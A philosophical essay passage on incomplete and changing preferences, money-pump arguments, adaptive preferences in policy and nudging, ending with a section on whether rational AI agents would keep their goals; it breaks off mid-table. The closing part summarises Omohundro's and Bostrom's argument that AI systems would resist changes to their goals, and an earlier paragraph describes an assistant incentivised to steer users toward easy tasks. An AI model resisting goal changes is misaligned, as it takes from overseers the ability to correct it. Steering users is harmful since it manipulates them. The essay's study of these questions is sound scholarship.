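Gaps in a preference ranking are easiest to understand when someone cares about several different things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function for this person would need a rate of exchange between freedom and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people build their preferences in stages, first evaluating the options by each of their values, then trying to weigh the results against one another, then deciding. The weighing sometimes fails, and even when it succeeds, the utility assigned to each option doesn't include the person's reasons for the trade-off.

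Amartya Sen had already argued in 1977 that one ranking has too little structure to describe a person. His article "Rational Fools", which proposed the ranking of rankings, also distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act to stop it, Sen would call that sympathy, because your own welfare is at stake. He would call it commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Commitment is clearest when people knowingly choose what is worse for themselves. Sen objected that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her view of what ought to happen and her actual choices, and he thought that someone who never needed to tell these apart would be a bit of a fool.

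An economist can answer that preferences in Hausman's broad sense already include commitments. This is a fair answer about completeness, since a woman who always keeps her promises, whatever the consequences for her, may have a complete ranking. Sen's distinction still gives reason to expect more gaps, because people who can easily trade coffee against tea may not know how much of their own comfort they would give up to keep a promise.

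### A set of utility functions

Economists can describe gaps precisely without giving up on utility. The mathematician Robert Aumann considered someone choosing between a cup of cocoa and a lottery whose prizes are coffee and tea. Suppose she likes coffee best and tea least, so that she prefers the lottery when coffee is very likely and the cocoa when it is very unlikely. There need be no exact chance of coffee at which she is indifferent. We can represent her by a set of utility functions, all of which give coffee 10 and tea 0, while cocoa scores anything from 4 to 6. If the chance of coffee is p, the lottery is worth 10p by all of them:

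| Chance of coffee | Value of the lottery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 3 | Every function favours cocoa |
| 50 per cent | 5 | The functions disagree |
| 51 per cent | 5.1 | The functions disagree |
| 70 per cent | 7 | Every function favours the lottery |

The step from 50 to 51 per cent is a small improvement that settles nothing. The general rule is:

P is at least as good as Q exactly when every utility function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q.

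Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent preferences among lotteries if those preferences meet the standard conditions other than completeness. The set is unique in a well-defined sense, so it describes the person about as definitely as a single utility function describes someone whose preferences are complete.

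A set of functions can determine what Aneri should choose even where her ranking has gaps. Suppose a coin toss has put her conservation contract in one of two envelopes and her police contract in the other, and the left envelope also contains £100. One of her functions scores conservation 8 and the police 6, another scores them the other way round, and the money adds 0.1. By both functions the left envelope is worth 7.1 and the right one 7, so she should take the left. Yet she knows that she would have no preference if she saw the contents. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed choices like this in 2010, and Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, calls the preferences behind them "mildly sweetened" and says they are common.

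Such a set still can't describe everyone. If every function puts A above B and B above C, every function also puts A above C, so the set can't represent someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incomplete and intransitive preferences together in data on people's choices under uncertainty. It notes that a model allowing both is possible in principle, but that nobody has yet built one in the form shared by the standard theories of risk.

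Gaps in an agent's preference ranking might even be useful. Suppose a general-purpose AI assistant can score 10 on easy instructions and 4 on hard ones. If it tries to maximise its total score across tasks, it has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easy instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the assistant to rank all outcomes within each task, but not to rank outcomes from different tasks against each other. It would then try to do each task well without favouring one over another, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

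### The professor and the dean

The usual argument that gaps and circles are irrational is that they cost people money. The oldest example, from 1955, concerns circles. A new professor can choose among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She would give up $500 in salary for each step up in rank, but she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. If she starts with the full professorship, she will pay the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship, which leaves her $60 poorer with the contract she started with.

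If she knew what the dean was planning, she could refuse the first swap. Gustafsson therefore describes a scheme that works on people who look ahead. She begins with the full professorship. The dean first offers to end the discussion for $20 and let her keep it. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant one. She reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer she would give up the full professorship for the assistant post, which she prefers.
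2. At the second offer she would therefore take the associate post, since the alternative is to end up as an assistant professor.
3. At the first offer her real choice is between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, so she pays the $20.

She pays for a job that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

### Aneri and the exploiter

The gap in Aneri's preferences makes her harder to exploit. She starts with the conservation job and the £100 bonus. Someone offers to swap it for the police job, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer the job she has. The same person then offers to swap the police job for conservation without the bonus, and she may accept that too. She would then be £100 worse off than if she had done nothing. But she could refuse either swap without going against her preferences, so the exploiter can't be sure of succeeding.

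Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down, which removes even this risk. Aneri can still take the police job, but she then won't swap it for conservation without the bonus, because she has already turned down conservation with the bonus.

If her firm preferences are transitive and she knows what is coming, the policy never makes her act against a preference. To do so, it would have to forbid an option because she had turned down a better one, and leave her only with options she liked less than the forbidden one. Every option still open to her would then be worse than the one she had turned down. She would have seen this coming and kept the better option.

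Gustafsson objects that the policy makes her care about the past. When she has the police job and the exploiter makes his second offer, the £100 is already a sunk cost. Only her preference between the remaining options should guide her, and she has none, so accepting the second swap can't be irrational. Since making both swaps clearly is irrational, he concludes that her mistake must be the first swap, which could leave her worse off and couldn't lead to anything she preferred. A rational person with gaps in her preferences would be cautious and refuse it.

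Caution protects her from this exploiter but exposes her to another. Suppose she has the conservation job with a £200 bonus and will receive up to four offers, one at a time, until she accepts one. Whatever the bonuses, she has a gap between the conservation job and the police job.

| | What she would get in exchange | What a cautious Aneri would do |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Conservation and £100 | Accept |
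| Second offer | Conservation and no bonus | Either |
| Third offer | Police and £100 | Accept |
| Fourth offer | Police and no bonus | Either |

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. She would therefore accept the third, because refusing it could leave her with the police job and no bonus, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the police job with £100. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between conservation with no bonus and the police job with £100, so again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her in conservation with no bonus. She accepts it to be safe, and so gives up £100 for nothing.

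Thornley's policy would save her. If she refuses the first offer, she must refuse the second, which is worse than the first. She may accept the third, and if she doesn't, she must refuse the fourth. She ends up with either the police job and £100 or conservation and £200.

Gustafsson accepts that someone may follow such a policy without being irrational, but he denies that rationality requires it, because he sees nothing wrong with abandoning a plan when you don't prefer to keep to it. His case for caution is hard to accept, though, when Aneri is certain that she will stick to the policy. He holds that she should still be cautious, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. But he agrees that it can depend on what she now expects to do, and if she is sure she won't accept a worse offer later, she has nothing to be cautious about.

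Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more generally that people avoid sure losses, even when they are uncertain what will happen, if they consider whole plans, set aside any plan that is worse than another, and keep to one of the rest. Petersen argues that choosing this way doesn't amount to having a complete ranking, and gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. If unforeseen options keep turning up, the mule's past choices may settle some of its later ones, but Petersen shows that they never settle all of them.

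Other ways of handling gaps do worse. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* argues that anyone who avoids choosing a worse strategy over a better one will end up maximising utility. Thornley replies that they consider only a short-sighted rule, on which a person turns down any swap that lowers her score on one of her utility functions. A person who follows this rule can miss a free gain. If Aneri had the conservation job with no bonus, and could swap it for the police job and then swap that for conservation with £100, she would refuse the first swap and never get the £100. Martin Peterson found a similar weakness in Hare's rule for the envelopes, and Kaivanto proposed a version that avoids it.

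Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, though his argument against cyclic preferences doesn't. If Aneri can keep the gap in her ranking without losing money, he hasn't shown that she must satisfy those three axioms either.

### Monday's ticket and Tuesday's

A change of mind can cost money even when the person has a complete ranking at every moment. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who wavers between two musicals. Say she has a ticket for *In the Heights*. On Monday she would rather see *Hamilton* and pays £1 to swap. On Tuesday she changes her mind and pays £1 to swap back. She now has the same ticket and is £2 poorer.

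Looking ahead helps here too. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz described three ways people deal with their own changes of mind. A chocolate lover might value a square tomorrow at half a square today, and a square in two days at 0.4 of a square today. On Monday she can eat 11 squares immediately, or wait and have 20 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday.

| | 11 squares on Monday | 20 squares on Tuesday | 30 squares on Wednesday |
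|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her on Monday | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Value to her on Tuesday | no longer available | 20 | 15 |

If she is naive, she plans on Monday to wait until Wednesday, but on Tuesday she eats the 20 squares, the option she liked least on Monday. If she has foresight, she knows she won't hold out, so she eats the 11 squares on Monday. Or she can bind herself, for instance by asking a friend to lock the chocolate away until Wednesday. On Monday she would give up to one square for that, the difference between 12 and 11.

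Her plans change because her discount doesn't grow at a steady rate. If a square in two days were worth half of a half, or 0.25, then 30 squares on Wednesday would be worth only 7.5 on Monday, and she would prefer Tuesday's 20 squares on both days. Strotz showed that, among people who discount in the same way every day, only those with a steady rate are safe from exploitation. With her actual discounts, she would agree on Monday to give up 9 of Tuesday's squares for 12 on Wednesday, since 9 × 0.5 is less than 12 × 0.4. On Tuesday she would trade those 12 for 7 that day, since 12 × 0.5 is less than 7, and so end up with two fewer squares than she started with and nothing in return.

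She could avoid that loss by foreseeing Tuesday's trade and refusing Monday's. But foresight can also lead people to pay. Suppose the theatregoer starts with a *Hamilton* ticket that she can exchange for nothing on Tuesday. On Monday, foreseeing that she will exchange it, she pays £1 to make it non-exchangeable. She sees *Hamilton* with £1 less than if she had simply kept the ticket, and on both days she would rather have had the £1. This has the same structure as the professor's $20 payment to her dean. But people who pay to lock up their savings don't seem irrational.

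### Ahmed against Pettigrew

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used an exploitation argument to criticise Parfit's view that people can reasonably care less about their future selves as their psychological connections to them weaken. Ahmed pointed out that these connections don't weaken at a steady rate. You will forget scratching your nose within an hour, but most of what you still remember in a year you will also remember an hour later. Someone who discounts as Parfit allows will therefore discount steeply at first and then hardly at all, as the chocolate lover does. Ahmed concludes that such a person is irrational because she is open to exploitation.

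Pettigrew questions whether such a person must discount in the same way every day, as Ahmed's argument requires. Someone whose first child was born today may be more closely connected to tomorrow's self than she would be after an ordinary day. He concedes that some people Parfit would defend are still exploitable, and that people who use his own weighted sum often are too. If Aneri always gives most weight to her present self, she would pay in her first week of police training for a future with more freedom at work, and a few years later she would pay to swap it for one with less.

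She could protect herself by giving every self the same weight all her life, but Pettigrew thinks this would be worse. Suppose she lives in an oppressive society that her past and present selves both score at 2. If she campaigns against the oppression, her past, present and future selves will all score the result at 4. If she lets herself get used to it, her future self will score the society at 9 while the other two still score it at 2, so the average is 4.3. With equal weights, she should therefore get used to the oppression rather than campaign against it.

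His main reply is that being exploitable doesn't make anyone irrational. The theatregoer has no particular reason to expect someone to make her exactly these offers on Monday and Tuesday. Competition may also protect her, since a broker who charges £1 a swap could be undercut by another who charges 10p. More importantly, no other preferences would have served her better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all along, she would have saved £2. But if Monday had been her only chance to choose, she would have picked the show that was worse by her actual Monday preferences.

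Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a man is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall and only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. He will pay £9 for a bet that wins £10 if Andi is under five feet, and for £4 he will sell someone a bet that wins £10 if Andi is under six feet. He loses at least £5 whatever Andi's height. The problem goes beyond the chance that he might meet a clever bookmaker, because some consistent set of beliefs would do better than his on average over the bets he could face, however tall Andi is. That calculation needs one fixed measure of how good the results are. The theatregoer has two, Monday's and Tuesday's, and they differ on which show is worth seeing.

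This seems right about her preferences but less convincing about her conduct if she knew on Monday that she would swap back, because £2 is a loss by both measures. She could have changed her mind without losing the money if she had not swapped the ticket.

### Single moments and whole series

Some philosophers would not criticise even her conduct. Brian Hedden holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment, a view often called time-slice rationality. If her payments on Monday and Tuesday were each sensible given what she wanted and believed at the time, no further requirement applies to the two days together. We wouldn't call two strangers irrational if one paid to swap a ticket and the other paid to swap it back. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, likewise suggests that rationality in action is a local matter, and argues that it doesn't require people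 to stick to their plans.

Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* (2023) that rationality does not require one complete and unchanging ranking. Her main example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with a long row of settings. Each step up pays him well and hurts so little more that he always prefers to take it. But he would far rather be at the first setting, with no money and no pain, than at the last, rich and in agony. No single step is a mistake by his preferences, yet together the steps take him to a setting he finds far worse than the first. Andreou thinks we can criticise him only by looking at the whole series, and that his preferences are not enough for this because they only compare options. He also judges some settings good and others terrible, and she thinks rationality requires him not to end up in a worse category than he could have reached.

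Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, replies that preferences can do more than Andreou allows if we apply them to the series. She uses a rule from tournament theory. Option A "covers" option B if the agent prefers A to B and to everything that B is preferred to. The full professorship covers the full professorship minus $20, so the rule lets the professor end up with any of the three contracts but forbids her to pay to stay where she is. Similarly, a setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money covers one with agony. To follow this rule, the professor and the self-torturer must at some point refuse a swap they would prefer to make.

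Andreou and Thoma seem to have the stronger argument about the self-torturer. A theory on which a man makes no mistake by going step by step into agony, knowing where he is going, leaves out something most of us want from advice. Their approach is harder to apply to people whose values change. It implies that the theatregoer shouldn't pay twice, but not which musical she should see, because she has two rankings and the rule for covered options needs one. Aneri has the same difficulty, with far more at stake.

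### Thoma's advice for the steady

Thoma also asks why losing $20 should matter to the professor. In her 2017 thesis, Thoma argues that money-pump arguments shift between two standards for judging choices. They start with people's preferences among whole options, such as contracts, but then rely on a more basic desire for money to explain why losing the $20 is bad. Once we judge by basic desires, the professor's preferences among contracts are only a summary of what she cares about, and the summary can be wrong. She may then have good reason to ignore it when following it would lose her money.

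So she can keep her circular preferences and still avoid losing money. When the dean's last offer arrives, she can refuse the assistant post just this once, or change her preferences for the afternoon and then change them back. Either way, she loses no prestige or salary that she could have had by following her preferences. But she does lose consistency, since she would choose the assistant post over the full professorship on some occasions and not on others. If she wants to choose the same way at different times and in different contexts, that loss gives her good reason to give up her circular preferences. Thoma concludes that the core requirements of decision theory bind only people who have this desire.

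Many people want their choices to be consistent over time, at least in part of their lives. A pension fund's trustees want next year's decisions to fit this year's, and so do the people whose money they look after. A manager who lets her staff decide things in her absence needs preferences that they can predict. Someone choosing whom to befriend or what to read may not care about consistency. Gustafsson would object that it is irrational to choose against what you prefer at the moment of choice. This objection has little force against someone who treats her preferences as a rough summary of her desires.

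Thornley wants to know what advanced AI systems will be like, rather than what rationality demands of them. Some AI safety researchers have argued that such systems will have to maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would lose things they value. Thornley's policy and Petersen's proof show that a system could have gaps in its preferences and still avoid such losses. They don't show that developers will build such systems, or that training will produce them.

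Even if Gustafsson is right and Aneri must close the gap in her ranking, his argument doesn't show which job she should rank first. Ranking either the police job or conservation first would protect her equally well from the exploiter, so she would need some other reason to choose between them.

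## Judging policies that change people's preferences

Aneri decides only for herself, but a government that builds a railway or taxes petrol decides for millions of people. Economists usually advise it by asking which policy would best satisfy those people's preferences. This works well unless the policy changes the preferences, as institutions sometimes do, in which case the economist has to choose whether to judge it by the old preferences or the new ones. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging a policy by preferences it changes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He suspects that economists have kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge policies by what individuals want.

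### One square, two councils

Suppose a council can use the town square as a car park or a street market, and residents tire of whichever they have after a few years. They get sick of the fumes if it is a car park, or of carrying their shopping to the edge of town if it is a market.

| | Car park | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by preferences formed under the car park | 4 | 7 |
| Judged by preferences formed under the market | 8 | 5 |

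Each policy looks better than the alternative when judged by the preferences people have before it is adopted. A council that goes by residents' present preferences will therefore keep rebuilding the square every few years, while one that goes by the preferences they would have after a change will never rebuild it, because it expects them to want the old square back.

If residents instead grew fond of whatever they had, the results would be reversed. The first council would leave the square alone, and the second would keep digging it up, and residents would approve each time. Adding the scores in the two rows wouldn't help, because they have no common unit.

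### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different worry in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't reach them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Similarly, a woman who grew up in a district without a girls' school may say that she never wanted to go to one. If a ministry cites her answer as a reason not to build a school, it is relying on a preference that the lack of a school created.

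Elster distinguished the fox from someone who has tasted the grapes and learned that they are sour. That person will go on refusing the grapes when they are within reach, whereas the fox would probably change his mind if somebody lowered the branch. Elster also distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves not to want what they can't have, as Stoics do.

Ignoring every preference that depends on a lack of options would go too far. Some people who don't want a yacht might want one if they were richer, but this hardly shows that they are deprived. A government that discards people's preferences also has to replace them with something, and may well use its own. Elster's argument is more convincing when someone defends a restriction by citing the contentment it produced.

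### Von Weizsäcker's improvements

Elster called preferences like the fox's "adaptive". Von Weizsäcker uses the word more broadly and without implying criticism, for people's tendency to value what they have more than they would if they had something else. He counts preferences as adaptive if someone who prefers B to A while used to A still prefers B once used to B. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. Someone whose preferences never change also meets this condition, but the residents who tire of their square don't.

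He then asks where people could get to by a series of improvements, each of which they prefer at the time to staying put. Suppose a villager's scores would change as follows:

| | Village | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| While used to the village | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| While used to the town | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| While used to the city | 2 | 7 | 11 |

She would refuse to move straight from the village to the city, but she would move to the town and, after a few years there, to the city. She would never want to make the journey back. Von Weizsäcker suggests that in this sense the city is better for her than the village, even though she doesn't think so now.

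This would be no use if a series of improvements could lead back to where it started. With two options the definition rules that out, since anyone who prefers Paris before and after moving won't return to Berlin. With three it doesn't. Von Weizsäcker gives this example, with each ranking running from best to worst:

- Used to A: B, A, C
- Used to B: C, B, A
- Used to C: A, C, B

Someone with these preferences approves of every move both before and after making it, yet goes from A to B to C and back to A.

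His simplest proof that such circles can't occur needs one more assumption, that any way of life scores highest with people who are used to it. The villager's table meets this, because the highest number in each column is the one given by someone used to that place. Her scores along the way are:

Village, once she is used to it: 5

Town, judged from the village: 6

Town, once she is used to it: 8

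City, judged from the town: 9

City, once she is used to it: 11

She moves only if doing so raises her score, and getting used to a place never lowers it. For a return to the village to be an improvement, she would have to score the village above 11 while living in the city. But nobody scores the village higher than villagers do, and they give it 5. The same reasoning applies to any number of moves.

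This proof compares scores given by different sets of preferences, the same comparison that made Aneri's choice difficult. Von Weizsäcker also has a much longer proof that uses only rankings. It assumes that people want more of the goods they consume, and it restricts how their tastes can differ from one situation to another. He also proves a converse. Suppose that improvements never go in a circle, and that what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on where they started. Then there is a single fixed ranking in which one option is above another exactly when a series of improvements leads from the lower option to the higher one. Economists could use this ranking much as they use an ordinary utility function.

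Habits fit von Weizsäcker's condition, and so do the migrants who kept buying the brands they grew up with. But Vanberg points out in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* that alcohol and tobacco fit it too. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would prefer a series of improvements to staying as they are, even if they knew their wants would change along the way. That is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano. But a non-smoker who could foresee a series of steps leading to forty cigarettes a day would presumably refuse to start, even though she would welcome each step when she came to it.

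Vanberg also worries that governments could use the fixed ranking to justify coercion. If the city is truly better for the villager, an official might feel entitled to move her there against her will, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. If our aim is for people to choose for themselves, we don't need a single correct ranking.

Von Weizsäcker's method partly answers Elster. The woman who says she never wanted schooling might accept an evening class, then want a certificate, and so on towards an education. The method would then rank an education above her present life, whatever she says today. But if she was brought up to refuse even the evening class, no series of improvements leads to an education, and the method provides no reason to think she is missing anything.

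### Climate policy and the taste for meat

Economists often assess climate policy with integrated assessment models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In 2018 William Nordhaus reported that the optimal policy in his model allowed more than 3°C of warming by 2100, although governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021), Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor side with the governments. They mainly criticise how the models handle catastrophic risks, but they also object that the models maximise a fixed utility function. If policy changes preferences, they argue, the total the models are supposed to maximise is undefined.

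Stern and colleagues expect more realistic assumptions about preferences to favour stronger action on climate change. A growing share of people care about the environment for its own sake, so future generations will probably put more weight on it than we do. Cutting emissions may also be less of a sacrifice than it seems. For example, Stern and colleagues suggest that people who come to prefer eating less meat may lose essentially nothing by doing so.

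Suppose a policy halves the amount of meat someone eats. Beforehand she would pay £400 a year to avoid the change, but once used to her new diet she would pay only £50. If the benefit to the climate is worth £150 a year, the policy fails by her old preferences and passes by her new ones. But judging by new preferences can also support doing nothing. Children who have never seen a coral reef may not miss it, so by their preferences the loss of the reefs would matter very little. Elster's fox gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, and anyone who relies on the new preferences about meat needs to explain why they are different.

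Stern and colleagues would rather set a "guardrail". Governments first rule out any path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, provided they can avoid it at moderate cost, and then look for the best way to stay within that limit. Legal limits on drivers' blood alcohol work similarly. Stern and colleagues say that changing preferences need not disrupt this approach. That seems right about the limit itself, because hardly anyone would want flooded cities, whether or not their preferences changed. It is less convincing about how to stay within it, because whether eating less meat is a smaller sacrifice than paying for more wind farms still depends on whether we use a meat-eater's present preferences or her future ones.

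The choice between old and new preferences matters less when a policy changes them only a little. If a slight rise in the price of beef reduced the £400 only to £395, an economist would nearly always reach the same verdict with either figure. But small changes can add up. A government could raise the price a little every year, with voters' approval each time, until voters had a diet they would have rejected at the outset, just as the villager arrived in the city.

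Some effects of changing preferences matter even to an official who only wants to hit a target. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) shows that a carbon tax has to be higher if it weakens people's willingness to cut emissions voluntarily, and lower if it strengthens that willingness. Suppose a firm's staff must cut 20 tonnes and each £1 of tax cuts half a tonne, so a £40 tax would do. If the staff feel that paying the tax is contribution enough and abandon 5 tonnes of voluntary cuts, the tax must be £50. If the tax inspires them to cut 5 tonnes more voluntarily, it need only be £30. To set the tax, the official needs only a forecast of behaviour. The paper also finds that governments can undervalue low-carbon infrastructure if they ignore its effect on how people like to travel. To count that effect as a benefit, a government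 has to give some weight to the new preferences.

### Looking for true preferences

Economists could avoid choosing between old and new preferences if people had stable preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. Behavioural economists often assume something like this. Suppose a customer takes cake when it is at the top of the menu and fruit when fruit is at the top. These economists try to work out what she would choose if she reasoned correctly, judge her welfare by that, and treat any other choice as an error. Critics call this approach preference purification.

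In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that preference purification pictures a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Economists assume that the agent inside knows what it wants. But if we take away the menu's effect on a customer's choice between cake and fruit, there may be no preference left to find.

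One reply is that purified preferences need not already exist in anyone's head. They could be the preferences a person ought to have, given her desires. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks this a better version of the idea but argues that it often fails too. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats at the same rent:

| | Size | Commute | Countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
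| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose someone is choosing between flats C, D and E, and prefers whichever flat of a pair has more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and countryside, and C beats E on commute and countryside, so her preferences form a cycle. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires her to break it. She could reverse any one of the three preferences, and each reversal would put a different flat at the top. If her desires don't settle how much commuting a bigger flat is worth, there is no fact about which ranking is truly hers.

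The same can happen with risk. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer €250 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of €250 million, a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion to an 11 per cent chance of €250 million. If money is all they care about, this violates the independence condition. They could become consistent by being more cautious in the second choice or less cautious in the first, and Thoma suspects that often nothing in their psychology determines which.

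An economist who reports one precise set of "true" preferences for such people has therefore added assumptions of their own. Thoma observes that writers on consumer choice tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and that one method of correcting choices about risk assigns everyone risk-neutral preferences. Health may be worth promoting, but a government that promotes it can't claim to be merely helping people get what they already want. The argument doesn't apply to plain mistakes. If someone with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing that it contains almonds, we know well enough that she would have preferred something without nuts.

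Thoma's argument is compatible with a more modest approach, which Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. They judge welfare by people's choices and accept that this won't always show which option is better. Suppose an employee pays 3 per cent of her salary into her pension if her employer enrols her at that rate, and 6 per cent if her employer enrols her at 6, but never stays at 15 per cent if enrolled at that rate. Both lower rates are then better for her than 15 per cent, but we can't rank them against each other. Bernheim defends relying on choice because people are the best judges of what matters to them. He would set aside a choice only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, as with the almond cake.

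We can extend this approach to the town square by treating the time before a policy and the time after it as two circumstances in which people choose. It would not rank the car park against the market, but a market with parking underneath might beat both under either set of preferences. This caution stops a council from claiming more support than it has. However, if the council can't afford underground parking, the approach won't help it choose between the car park and the market.

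### Nudges that people approve of afterwards

A nudge, such as putting fruit at the top of a menu, changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off for it. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later saw a problem with this test: some nudges lead to experiences that change people's values, so people may approve of the nudge only because it changed them.

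Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man who slightly prefers to remain childless but would love being a parent if he adopted. His scores are:

| | Childless | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of it, so the nudge passes the original test. But the government has steered him towards something he didn't want and changed what he wants in the process.

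Requiring the man's approval both before and after the nudge would rule it out, but Pettigrew describes a second man for whom this test isn't enough. He scores childlessness at 120 and parenthood at 128, and would keep those scores if he didn't adopt. If he did, his whole life would come to seem worse to him, and he would score parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He would approve of the nudge at both times, even though it would replace a life he would score at 120 while living it with one he would score at 12.

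Pettigrew's alternative is to ask whether the nudge is favoured, before and after, by the person's weighted sum over his past, present and future selves. If each man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight before deciding, the totals are:

First man, parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining childless

Second man, parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for remaining childless

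The test rejects the second nudge, as it should. Surprisingly, it approves the first, which made the original test look too permissive, provided the man also gives most weight to his present self after adopting. Pettigrew can say that this nudge is now legitimate by the man's own way of weighing his future, not just because he will be pleased. But the verdict depends heavily on the 128. If he would score parenthood at 20 after adopting, the total would be 11 and the government should leave him alone, although he would be just as sure afterwards that he preferred being a parent.

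A government would find such numbers hard to discover, and many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew would allow a nudge in that case only with strong evidence that the person would, on reflection, choose weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise officials would be shaping citizens' ends, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools. Thoma's argument about the flats also suggests that there may be no fact about which weights the man would choose.

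### Sugden's opportunities

Robert Sugden would stop judging policies by preferences altogether. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he tries to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics (Collins, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*). On this view, economists should recommend arrangements that each person could accept as being to their own advantage, rather than advise an imaginary planner who looks after everyone's welfare. Sugden thinks people can agree to want opportunity, meaning the chance to get whatever they might turn out to want and be willing to pay for. Someone who takes cake one day and fruit the next has reason to want both on the menu, and nobody needs to find out which she truly prefers.

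By this standard, the fox is worse off without the grapes whether he wants them or not, because he has fewer opportunities. The standard also supports building the girls' school without judging whether the woman's preferences are distorted. But it can't rank two policies when each offers something the other doesn't, so it can't settle the council's choice between a car park and a market. Some people also want fewer opportunities, like the man who stays out of the bar because he knows he would drink. Sugden doubts that many people want others to restrict their options, though a policy for drinkers or gamblers may have to account for those who do.

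The nudge into parenthood leaves every option open, so counting opportunities gives no reason to object to it. Someone who finds it sinister needs another reason, such as Pettigrew's fear of a government that decides what its citizens will want.

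## Whether a rational agent would keep its goals

A man whose government wants to nudge him into adopting a child could object as soon as he learned of the plan. He would be delighted once he had adopted, but for now he would rather stay childless, and he may see no reason to let a preference he doesn't yet have decide the matter.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would protect their own goals unless their designers prevented it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it wants now. Its present goal therefore gives it a strong reason to keep arsonists away from its code.

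Bostrom (2012) generalises the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. It will change its other goals when they no longer serve its final ones.

An agent can have reason to keep its goals even if it doesn't value constancy. In a common illustration, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to commit murder. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to be murdered and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Bostrom thinks that for software, the motive to preserve goals may be even more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to care which copy survives, as long as some copy keeps pursuing its goal.

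According to the circularity argument, an agent that uses its own utility function to compare utility functions will favour the one it has. Omohundro and Bostrom in effect turn this into a prediction they can make without knowing the agent's goal. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, we may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour just by assuming it is minimally rational about means. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational, because such a man could still be brilliant at planning.

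### Paperclips and cakes

Whether a rational agent would keep its goals depends on how it scores the future. Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and tonight it could switch to wanting cakes. It makes 10 paperclips today either way. Tomorrow it will make another 10 paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 30 cakes if it switches.

| How the agent scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch |
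|---|---|---|
| By its present goal on both days | 20 | 10 |
| By the goal it holds on each day | 20 | 40 |
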